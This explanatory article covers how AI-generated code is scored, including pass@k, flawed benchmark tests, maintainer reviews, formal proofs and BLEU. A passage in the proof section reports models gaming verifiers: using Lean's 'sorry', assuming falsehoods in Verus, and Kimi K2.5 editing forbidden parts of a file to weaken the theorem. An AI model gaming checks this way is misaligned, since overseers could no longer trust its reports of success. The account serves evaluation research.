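# Scoring AI-written code for correctness apart from fluency, and checking how sure the model says it is

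## Background: a program, a test and a stated probability

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write computer programs from a description in ordinary language. These programs can be tidy and well explained but wrong, even when the model rates them as almost certain to work. People who evaluate AI-written code therefore try to measure what a program does separately from how it reads, and to compare the model's stated confidence with the results of running the code.

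### Three programs for one task

The task is to write a function that takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and returns True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold, and False otherwise. It is the first problem in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, released alongside Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. A tidy solution compares every number with every later one:

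```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(numbers)):
            if abs(numbers[i] - numbers[j]) < threshold:
                return True
    return False
```

Here is another, just as tidy, which compares each number only with its neighbour, the next one in the list:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
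    for i in range(len(numbers) - 1):
        gap = abs(numbers[i + 1] - numbers[i])
        if gap < threshold:
            return True
    return False
```

And here is an ugly one:

```python
def has_close_elements(n, t):
    x = 0; q = len(n)
    while x < q*q:
        a = x // q; b = x % q
        if a != b and abs(n[a] - n[b]) < t: x = q*q + 1
        else: x = x + 1
    return x > q*q
```

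The ugly program uses a single counter to run through every combination of positions, then reuses that counter to signal that it has found a close pair. The program is correct, though hardly anyone would want to maintain it.

For the list [1.0, 5.0, 1.1] and a threshold of 0.5, the correct answer is True, because 1.0 and 1.1 are only 0.1 apart. The all-pairs program and the ugly program both return True. The neighbours program computes only the gaps from 1.0 to 5.0 (4.0) and from 5.0 to 1.1 (3.9). Both exceed the threshold, so it returns False. When the same numbers are sorted, as in [1.0, 1.1, 5.0], the close pair is adjacent, and all three programs return True. Someone who tested only the sorted list would have no reason to suspect the neighbours program.

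Comparing neighbours is a correct method on a sorted list. *SolidCoder* (2026) reproduces a model's answer to this task that sorts the numbers first and then compares each with the next. The faulty program lacks only the line that sorts. Real models do leave that line out. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) shows two programs that the open model CodeLlama wrote for a single task, one that compares all pairs and passes its tests, and another that checks only adjacent elements and fails.

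### Tests, hidden tests and benchmarks

A unit test runs a small piece of a program on one chosen input and compares the result with the known right answer. In Python it can be a single line, which stops with an error if the comparison fails:

```python
assert has_close_elements([1.0, 5.0, 1.1], 0.5) == True
```

HumanEval's description of the task includes two worked examples, which the model sees. HumanEval then scores the program on seven hidden tests, which use other inputs that the model doesn't see. BigCode's *Dataset Card for HumanEvalPack*, which documents an extended version of HumanEval, prints both sets, so anyone can work through them by hand. The neighbours program passes both worked examples and five of the seven hidden tests. It fails on [1.0, 2.0, 5.9, 4.0, 5.0] with threshold 0.95, where 5.9 and 5.0 are 0.9 apart with a 4.0 between them, and on a list in which 2.0 occurs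 twice with three other numbers in between.

The same dataset contains a version with a planted bug that is easier to catch. It compares all pairs but omits `abs`, the step that makes a negative difference positive. It returns True on the first worked example, [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] with threshold 0.5, because 1.0 minus 2.0 is −1.0, which is less than 0.5. Running the visible examples would expose this bug, but the neighbours program passes them all.

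Evaluators hide some tests because a model that can see every test can write a program that works only on those inputs. Under the rule in *Relic* (2026), evaluators may withhold test inputs but should publish requirements. If a description asks for support of two file formats, for example, a test of a third measures something nobody requested. By the same rule, an unsorted list is a fair hidden test here because the description covers any two numbers, but a test requiring a special error message for an empty list would not be fair.

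Visible and hidden test results can differ substantially. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test, both functional and security, failed hidden ones. Hidden tests are also finite and can miss errors. HumanEval averages 7.7 tests per problem, and a later version, HumanEval+, adds roughly 764 more to each, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

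A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, so that different models take the same test. HumanEval is one benchmark, and SWE-bench is a much larger one. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) describes SWE-bench as 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model must repair a reported problem in existing software, and the repair counts only if all the relevant tests pass. In February 2026, OpenAI explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from SWE-bench, because some tests were flawed and material from the tasks had leaked into models' training data.

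### What pass@1 reports

The usual score on such a benchmark is pass@1, the share of tasks on which one generated program passes all the tests. *SpecCoder* (2026) justifies the single attempt by the way developers work: they typically rely on the first program they get. The scoring is all or nothing. The neighbours program passes five tests out of seven and earns zero, the same as a program that crashes on its first line. (*SpecCoder* reports the average fraction of tests passed as well, and on that measure the neighbours program would earn 0.71.)

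Because a model can write a different program each time, a single attempt per task is a noisy measurement. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per task and counted how many passed. If c out of n programs pass, the estimate of pass@1, the chance that a single program passes, is c/n for that task, and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. They also defined pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. They estimated it for each task as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n all fail.

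An average pass rate can hide large differences between problems. Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems for which their largest Codex model had single-attempt pass probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On a benchmark of just those three, pass@1 would be about 36%, which doesn't match the model's chance of solving any of them.

Codex reached 28.8% on all of HumanEval in 2021. The best models now score close to the maximum on simple tasks. On *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of basic reliability that isn't specific to code, the top five reach 96% to 98% pass@1. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) is harder. It tests whether coding agents (models that can run software and edit its files by themselves) can discover bugs in interactive programs, and the best of fifteen agents passes 59.0% of 200 tasks. The three-program example is far easier than what current systems attempt, but it is useful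 because a reader can check every step.

### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model writes a program one token at a time. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a bit of punctuation. The model takes the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token, selects one, appends it and repeats. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If it selects "all", it computes new probabilities for the next token, and "the" now gets 0.77. The selection may be a random draw according to these probabilities, so the same request can produce the all-pairs program one time and the neighbours program another.

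The tokens a model reads may not match the units a programmer would recognise in code. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of ".factorial", which one model's tokenizer splits into ".factor" and "ial". Adding a space after the dot changes the tokens but not what the code does, and in this example it turned the model's wrong translation of the program into a correct one.

The token probability is the probability the model gave to a token it wrote. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, explains how to obtain these probabilities as logarithms and combine them over a whole text. Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of that exact text, and averaging them gives a typical confidence per token, but neither result is the probability that the program works. For fifty tokens at 0.96 each, the product is about 0.13 and the average is 0.96.

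The tidy programs above show why. They are identical up to `for i in range(len(numbers)`, where one continues with a bracket and the other with a minus sign. Suppose the model gave the minus sign a probability of only 0.4, and each of the other 49 tokens in the neighbours program 0.97. (These numbers are invented.) The average is still 0.96, barely below the 0.97 it would have been without the dip. The minus sign also wasn't a mistake when the model wrote it, because a correct all-pairs program can begin the same way. The error is in how the finished function handles an unsorted list, not in any single token.

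Rathnasuriya and Yang found that the average token probability of CodeLlama's programs for HumanEval+ was nearly the same when they passed (0.962) as when they failed (0.956). CodeLlama is one of four open models they tested, all small by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tested thousands of single-line completions. Only 52% of those with an average token probability above 90% passed.

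The probability a model assigns to its own code still helps somewhat in picking correct programs. Chen and colleagues generated 100 programs per problem with an improved version of Codex and kept the one with the highest average log probability. This solved 44.5% of the problems, against 37.7% with a single program. Using the tests themselves to choose would have solved 77.5%.

### Adding a sentence of confidence

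A model's stated confidence is the answer it writes when asked how likely its program is to work, such as "95% sure". The model generates this answer token by token, like the rest of its text, so it can write "60% sure" while giving the token "60" a probability of 0.99. Spiess and colleagues obtain a stated confidence by calling the model again with the task and the finished program, and asking it to judge the code.

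Suppose each of the three programs comes with a short note. The all-pairs program and the neighbours program have the same note, "Checks every pair. 95% sure." The ugly program's note is "Checks every pair. 60% sure, unsorted lists untested."

| Program | [1.0, 1.1, 5.0] | [1.0, 5.0, 1.1] | HumanEval's hidden tests | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, tidy | pass | pass | 7 of 7 | 95% |
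| Neighbours, tidy | pass | fail | 5 of 7 | 95% |
| All pairs, ugly | pass | pass | 7 of 7 | 60%, unsorted lists untested |

A program is correct if it does what its specification requires on every input it is meant to handle. A verification outcome is only the result of whichever check somebody ran, so a wrong program can still pass, as the first column of results shows.

An answer is coherent when its parts agree. The neighbours answer is incoherent because the program is described in the note as checking every pair, but it compares only adjacent numbers. Changing the note to "Checks each number against the next" would make the answer coherent, but the program would be just as wrong.

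Fluency is how natural and readable the code and its prose are, regardless of what the code does. Both tidy programs score higher on fluency than the ugly one, but fluency doesn't help in choosing between the tidy ones.

A single program can't show whether the stated confidence was warranted, because someone who is right to say 95% will still be wrong one time in twenty. Spiess and colleagues use the comparison with weather forecasting, where a 70% forecast of rain is sound if it rains on 70% of the days that get one. Checking stated confidence in code likewise takes many programs. The table does show an unhelpful ranking, with a wrong program at 95% and a right one at 60%. If the ugly program's note had come with the neighbours program instead, the number would have been less misleading, and the remark about unsorted lists would have led a reader straight to the fault.

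A single overall grade mixes up correctness and readability. Suppose a reviewer gives each program one mark out of ten for working and another for reading well, then averages them. The neighbours program gets 0 and 10, and the ugly program gets 10 and 0. Both average 5, although only the ugly program is usable.

Relying on pass@1 alone avoids that confusion by ignoring everything except whether the code passes its tests. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists readability, maintainability and consistency of style among the qualities that scores based on running the code don't cover. These omissions matter in practice because, as *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) notes, many repairs that passed their unit tests later failed a project's broader automatic checks, either for style or because they had broken something elsewhere. Pass@1 also leaves out confidence,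 as Rathnasuriya and Yang point out. A model that says it is "95% sure" of every program it writes gets the same score as one that says so only for programs that pass.

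## Correctness and how it is verified

A precise program specification has a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines how the output must relate to the input. The program is correct if, for every input that meets the precondition, it finishes and its output meets the postcondition.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collects 189 tasks, one of which is to remove the element at position k from a list, counting positions from 0. The precondition is that k is smaller than the length of the list. The postcondition is that the result is one element shorter, everything before position k is unchanged, and everything after it has moved one place to the left. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, [1, 2, 4, 5] meets the postcondition. The result [1, 2, 4] is too short, [2, 2, 4, 5] changes an earlier element, and [1, 2, 4, 4] gets a later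 one wrong. With k = 5 the precondition fails, so no output counts as an error.

The close-pairs task from HumanEval has a one-line specification: for every list x and threshold t, the output is True exactly when there are two different positions i and j with |x_i − x_j| < t. It places no requirements on loops or variable names, so the ugly program could meet it. Researchers used to score generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution, often with BLEU, a measure of overlapping words. Chen and colleagues argued for running the code instead, partly because wrong programs from Codex often had higher BLEU scores than right ones.

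### Why no general checker exists

Ideally, a checker would take any program and any specification and return the right verdict. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules this out. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Meeting the close-pairs specification is such a property, and a short construction shows the difficulty:

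```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    mystery()
    return all_pairs(numbers, threshold)
```

Here `all_pairs` is the correct program from before, and `mystery` is any other program that can affect the rest of the function only by running forever. If `mystery` stops, the function is correct. If it runs forever, the function never returns an answer and is wrong. A perfect correctness checker could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

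The theorem leaves room for proofs about particular programs, and the all-pairs program is easy to prove correct. But even short programs can be hard to prove correct. In one HumanEval task, the program must return the odd numbers in a Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces an odd n with 3n + 1 until it reaches 1. The obvious program stops on every input only if the Collatz conjecture is true. In another, the program must return the n-th prime Fibonacci number, which exists for every n only if there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers. In May 2026, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) classed formal versions of both tasks as infeasible because they depended on open conjectures.

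Testing every input is also impractical. A function of two 64-bit integers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Evaluators instead run the program on a sample of inputs, ask for a proof against a formal specification, or have an expert read the code. Each of these methods can misjudge a program, for different reasons. Without any of them, evaluators can still compare several programs generated for the same task. If only one output is correct for a given input, two programs that disagree on it can't both be right.

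### Working out pass@k

Most published scores count test results. Suppose a model writes n = 10 programs for a task and c = 3 of them pass. The estimator 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) gives, for one program and for five:

- k = 1: 1 − C(7, 1)/C(10, 1) = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30
- k = 5: 1 − C(7, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92

Of the 252 ways to choose five programs out of ten, 21 avoid all three passing programs, which is a fraction of 1/12. Multiplying probabilities gives the same fraction. The first passing program is outside the chosen five with probability 5/10, the second with probability 4/9 if the first is outside, and the third with probability 3/8 if the first two are. With 200 programs per task, the binomial coefficients that give the counts become enormous, so Chen and colleagues compute the product.

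Treating 0.30 as the model's true success rate gives 1 − (1 − 0.30)^5, or about 0.83. That is correct if the true rate is 0.30, but the evaluator doesn't know the true rate, and another batch of ten programs might contain one pass or five. With a true rate of 0.30, this shortcut underestimates on batches with few passes by more than it overestimates on batches with many, so it averages only 0.76 over many batches. The estimator of Chen and colleagues is too high for this batch, but its average over many batches is exactly the true 0.83.

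A pass@5 of 0.92 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five programs works. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score when an oracle that knows the tests in advance picks the best program. A developer who takes the first program has only the pass@1 chance of success, 0.30. Varied output also helps more when k is high. One Codex model scored best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8, where a higher temperature makes the output more random.

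Whatever the value of k, the score depends on the tests being right. A test suite can pass a wrong program (a false acceptance) or fail a right one (a false rejection). If 60 of 100 programs are correct, and the tests pass 10 of the wrong ones and fail 10 of the right ones, the score is still 60% even though 20 verdicts are wrong. Those wrong verdicts would also distort any comparison with the model's stated confidence.

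### Tests that pass wrong programs

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of false acceptance in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* In one example, ChatGPT wrote a program to return the sorted common elements of two lists. The program sorts the elements but then converts the result to a Python set, which doesn't keep the order. It passed HumanEval's tests because their small examples happened to come out sorted. For two lists that both contain 6, 8 and 1, it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

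EvalPlus, which Liu and colleagues released in May 2023, creates extra tests in stages. It first gives ChatGPT the task's reference solution and some existing inputs, and ChatGPT writes about 30 new inputs. EvalPlus then makes small mechanical changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about 1,000 more. It runs the reference solution and the model's program on all of them and compares the outputs. For 83 of the 164 tasks, Liu and colleagues also wrote preconditions by hand, so that a program couldn't fail on an input it was never meant to handle.

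With about 80 times as many tests, GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. The ranking also changed. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, an open model, had tied with ChatGPT on the old tests but beat it on the new ones with 64.6%. Phind-CodeLlama went from slightly behind ChatGPT to nearly four points ahead. The old tests had overstated some models' scores more than others', so they were unreliable even for comparing models.

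Which tests were used mattered more than how many. Liu and colleagues cut the suite to about 16 tests per task, and GPT-4 still scored only 78.0%. When they selected tests purely by coverage, so that together the tests ran every branch of the reference code, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, hardly lower than with the original tests. Selecting inputs that had exposed errors in other models' programs lowered the score to 78.7%. A test can run a faulty line without producing a wrong answer, as the sorted list did for the neighbours program.

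EvalPlus checks programs against HumanEval's reference solutions, but Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of the 164. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow. One date checker lacked a pair of brackets and treated 31 December 1999 as invalid, an error that HumanEval's original tests had missed. If Liu and colleagues hadn't first rewritten the solutions, the extra tests in EvalPlus would have failed a correct date checker for disagreeing with the faulty one.

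### Tests that fail right programs

SWE-bench takes its tests from real software projects. Each task has some tests that fail before the repair and pass afterwards, and others that check that the rest of the software still works. Both groups are hidden from the model. Because developers write the tests for their own fix, a different fix can be just as good and still fail them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI's o3 model had not solved these 138 tasks consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even with a working solution.

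In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, requiring implementation details that the description left open. One task, from the code-checking tool pylint, is to show type hints in diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a program that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking behaviour that the description didn't specify. For example, the developers of sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in one change. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

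The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which a strong model often failed. That is 82 flawed tasks, or at least about 16% of the benchmark, since nobody audited the other 362 in the same way. Auditing only tasks that the model often failed also makes it hard to find tests that accept wrong code, because models tend to pass tasks with lenient tests. The flaws in the 82 tasks remained even though three experts had examined each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in 2024 to select these 500.

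Unfair tests can also favour models that have seen the answers. One task from the web framework Django requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. A model that worked only from the description would have failed most of them.

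OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* presented an audit of 100 of its tasks, chosen at random. Many had tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task asks for a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. In another project, the developers had made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark uses tests from before they fixed it, so a correct program fails.

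OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about five months later, in a second audit that *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates to July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks from the 731 in the benchmark's public part. AI agents then investigated each one by reading the project's code and running its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process labelled 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

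The company sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests, its new name for narrow tests.
- Underspecified prompts, its new name for wide tests, where hidden tests check requirements that a developer couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests, which check so little that an incomplete program can pass.
- Misleading prompts, which steer the model towards behaviour that the tests reject. In a task from the OpenLibrary project, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports, the description asks for one space and the hidden test accepts only two.

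The engineers flagged false acceptances more often than the pipeline did. Low coverage was the flaw they named most often on 9.4% of the tasks, while the pipeline's figure was only 4.1%. Neither count includes flaws in the 445 tasks that the filter let through. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which suggests lenient tests or remembered answers. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would yield only 70%, so at least ten points of that 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts for each task, so outsiders can't recalculate scores on the sound ones.

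### What maintainers accept

An expert reading the code can accept an unexpected function name and notice a fault that no test covers. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers of open-source projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Five models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote the changes to solve 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions, as they would in their normal work, without being told whether a human or a model had written it.

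The maintainers' judgement was noisy. The researchers mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The researchers therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. In the main comparison, they counted changes that had failed the benchmark's tests as rejected, without a review. On the adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Before the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points. Even after allowing for noise, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

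The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't solve the reported problem or had bugs, and others damaged other parts of the project. In both cases, the program was wrong but had passed the tests. The maintainers also rejected changes for code quality, because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Such changes can still behave correctly on every input, so the 24 points don't measure the share of programs that wrongly passed.

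The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also judged more of its test-passing changes functionally wrong. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. GPT-5 did worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

The researchers did not call this a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise the change after a review, and better instructions might remove many of the complaints about style. The sample covers three of the benchmark's twelve projects and one way of running the agents. The maintainers worked on old problems without the projects' usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human changes. They also overlooked missing tests, which favoured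 the AI. Newer models might do better. The gap seemed to be widening by about 10 points a year, but the trend was weak and largely disappeared when the researchers included only models that were the best available when released.

The maintainer study is in some tension with OpenAI's audit. The study assumed that a change that failed the tests was never good enough to merge. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes from 27 tasks and found only one task (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid change. The tasks weren't chosen at random, and even a random sample of 27 would be compatible with a rate of up to 19%. OpenAI, meanwhile, had deliberately looked where false rejections were likely, so both findings can be true. The maintainer study's researchers got similar results when they corrected for the 3.7%.

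Some evaluators now write the maintainers' standards into the benchmark. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and the others receive a weighted score. In October 2026 the top score was 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5. Blocking criteria cover design as well as correctness, so a working program can score zero if the developers wouldn't merge it.

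Cognition also grades some requirements that the instructions leave out. If a prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the model should fix both. This resembles the wide tests OpenAI objected to. The difference is whether a competent developer could work out the requirement from the instructions and the existing code. Reviewers won't always agree on whether a developer could, which may be one reason OpenAI's engineers and its pipeline produced different counts.

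### What a proof adds

*AlgoVeri* (2026) points out that a formal specification, unlike a unit test, covers all valid inputs. In verified code generation, the model writes a program and a proof that the program meets such a specification, and an automated proof checker then examines the proof. Dafny and Verus automate much of the reasoning, while a Lean proof consists of explicit steps.

A proof for the all-pairs program would first show that, each time the outer loop finishes with a position, no number at or before that position is close to any later number. If the program returns True, it has just found a close pair. If it reaches the last line, this holds for every position, so no close pair exists. The same argument fails for the neighbours program, because comparing adjacent numbers doesn't show whether numbers further apart are close.

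A checker that works properly won't accept an invalid proof, but a missing proof is weak evidence that the program is wrong, because the model may have written a correct program and failed to prove it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 formal specifications, and models were asked to write both a program and a proof. They had five attempts on most tasks, with the checker's error messages to help them. At least one of nine models succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The models wrote programs easily but struggled with the proofs, so the low figure for Lean is a poor guide to how many of the programs were wrong.

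Models can also get past the checker without a real proof. Lean's placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and a Verus program can assume something false, which makes anything provable. Bursuc and colleagues screened for such tricks and stopped models from altering the specification. Sosso and colleagues had to add similar protection after the open model Kimi K2.5 repeatedly edited parts of the file it wasn't allowed to change, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove.

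Even a genuine proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification describes what somebody wanted. Suppose the close-pairs specification required only that the list contain a close pair whenever the output is True. The neighbours program meets this specification because it returns True only when it finds two adjacent numbers that are close. A model could write a correct proof of this, and the program would still miss the close pair in [1.0, 5.0, 1.1]. A program that always returns False would also meet this specification.

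Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random selection of successful results by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language or benchmark. In these cases the proofs were valid, but they established something other than what the original task required.

The evidence from *CLEVER* (2025) is more striking. This benchmark turns 161 HumanEval tasks into Lean. The model reads the description, writes its own formal specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that this meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system got through the whole process on more than one task. Sosso and colleagues tried again in 2026 with agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and the best result was 59 tasks. (The original systems were older and had ten minutes per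 task, so newer models account for only part of the improvement.)

The agents also reported that many of the references were wrong. Sosso and colleagues counted 80 flawed references out of 161, and the creators of *CLEVER* reviewed and accepted all 80 findings. Most of the flaws were mistakes in writing Lean. In 15 tasks, for example, the author had written "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". If P says that the input is valid, the faulty version requires every input to be valid, which no program can ensure. The rest were errors of meaning, most often a misreading of the description (21 tasks).

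Many of the flawed reference specifications could still be satisfied. Claude proved programs correct against them in 34 tasks, GPT-5.4 in 33 and Kimi in 24. The agents succeeded more often when the flaw made the specification weaker, as with the half-specification above. Trying to prove programs against the references exposed only about half of the flaws, far fewer than comparing each reference with a second, independently written specification.

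Comparing specifications is also difficult because an ordinary description can have more than one reasonable reading. In 13 further tasks, the reference and the agents' specification were both sound but not equivalent. They differed most often on inputs at the edge of what the description covers. *CLEVER* scores these as failures, the same kind of false rejection that a narrow test produces. When Sosso and colleagues accepted any reasonable specification and set aside four tasks with other defects, the agent built on Claude completed 151 of the remaining 157. The agents themselves judged which specifications were reasonable, and the researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand.

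The best provers now have little trouble with single short functions. Most tasks in existing Lean benchmarks are of this kind, as *P³* (2026) notes, but in real software several functions often share data and must stay consistent with one another. *P³* covers such cases with tasks drawn from 108 open-source libraries. The specifications for these tasks have to describe how the functions work together, which gives their writers more to get wrong.

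## Fluency and how it is measured

Renaming every variable in a program doesn't affect whether it passes its tests, but it can make the program much harder to read. Researchers measure at least four things that could be called fluency: how probable the code is under a language model, how closely it resembles a reference program, how easy it is to read, and how well written the explanation around it is. The same program can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another, and none of them requires running the program.

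### How predictable the code is

In *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012), Hindle and colleagues conjectured that people mostly write simple, repetitive programs even though programming languages allow endless variety, much as everyday speech is simpler than poetry. They tested this with n-gram models, which predict each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, using counts of how often each sequence occurs in a training collection. Cross-entropy measures how surprising a text is under the model. It is the average of −log₂ p over all tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The value of −log₂ p is one bit when p is 1/2 and eight bits when p is 1/256.

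For English, cross-entropy fell from about 10 bits per token to just under 8 as the models used more context. For Java it was far lower, in some cases under 2 bits (2 bits is the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens). To test whether Java's strict grammar explained this, Hindle and colleagues trained a model on each of ten projects and tested it on the other nine. Every project was more predictable from its own code than from the others'. Much of the regularity therefore comes from a project's own vocabulary and conventions, so a program that is natural in one project can look odd in another.

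If ordinary code is predictable, surprising code may be more likely to contain bugs. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) examined 8,296 bug-fixing changes in ten Java projects. Buggy lines were less predictable than other lines on average, and became more predictable once developers had fixed them. Inspecting the least predictable lines first found bugs about as efficiently as following the warnings of two standard bug-finding tools. But Ray and colleagues expected many exceptions, in which correct lines look strange or buggy lines look normal.

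People wrote those bugs. A language model's own bugs should be harder to find this way, because CodeLlama's failing programs had nearly the same average token probability as its passing ones.

Predictability seems to capture part of what makes code readable. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) kept the code before a variable's declaration fixed and changed only the variable's name. Names that suited the context were easiest for a small code model to predict, and vague, misleading or scrambled names were progressively harder. Averaging over a whole file hides much of this detail. Wang and Barr cite earlier work in which a file's cross-entropy predicted judgements of maintainability less well than a count of its logical lines.

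### How BLEU and CodeBLEU compute a score

BLEU dates from 2002, when its inventors designed it to compare machine translations with human ones. Applied to code, it works as follows:

1. Split the candidate program and the reference program into tokens.
2. For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, find the fraction of the candidate's n-token sequences that also occur in the reference. Each occurrence in the reference can be matched only once.
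3. Take the geometric mean of the four fractions.
4. If the candidate is shorter than the reference, multiply by e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate.

The tidy all-pairs program, used as the reference, has 54 tokens if every word, number and symbol counts as one and indentation is ignored. Changing `True` to `False` in its second-to-last line makes the function return False for every input. Of the 54 single tokens, 53 still match, because the changed program contains two `False` tokens and the reference contains only one. Two of the 53 two-token sequences, three of the 52 three-token sequences and three of the 51 four-token sequences also no longer match. The resulting score is (53/54 × 51/53 × 49/52 × 48/51)^(1/4), or about 0.957.

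| Candidate | Correct? | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | BLEU (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, `True` changed to `False` | no | 53/54 | 51/53 | 49/52 | 48/51 | 95.7 |
| Neighbours, tidy | no | 41/46 | 34/45 | 27/44 | 22/43 | 57.0 |
| All pairs, ugly | yes | 25/76 | 9/75 | 2/74 | 0/73 | 0 |

The neighbours program loses some of its score because it is eight tokens shorter than the reference. The ugly program, the only correct one of the three, comes last with a score of zero because it shares no run of four tokens with the reference. Some versions of BLEU add a small amount to each count to avoid a zero, but the score would still be low.

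In *CodeBLEU*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) tried to fix this by averaging BLEU with three other scores. The first matches single tokens but gives the language's keywords five times the weight of other tokens. The second compares syntax trees, which represent how statements and expressions nest, by finding the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate, ignoring names. The third compares data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others.

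The CodeBLEU paper scores a short Java function as an example. The candidate has the wrong number type in two places, a misnamed variable and a missing closing bracket. Its BLEU is 75.43 and its keyword-weighted score is 74.91. It matches 13 of 21 subtrees (61.90) and two of three data-flow links (66.67). Weighting the four scores equally gives a CodeBLEU of 69.73, still fairly high for a program that won't compile.

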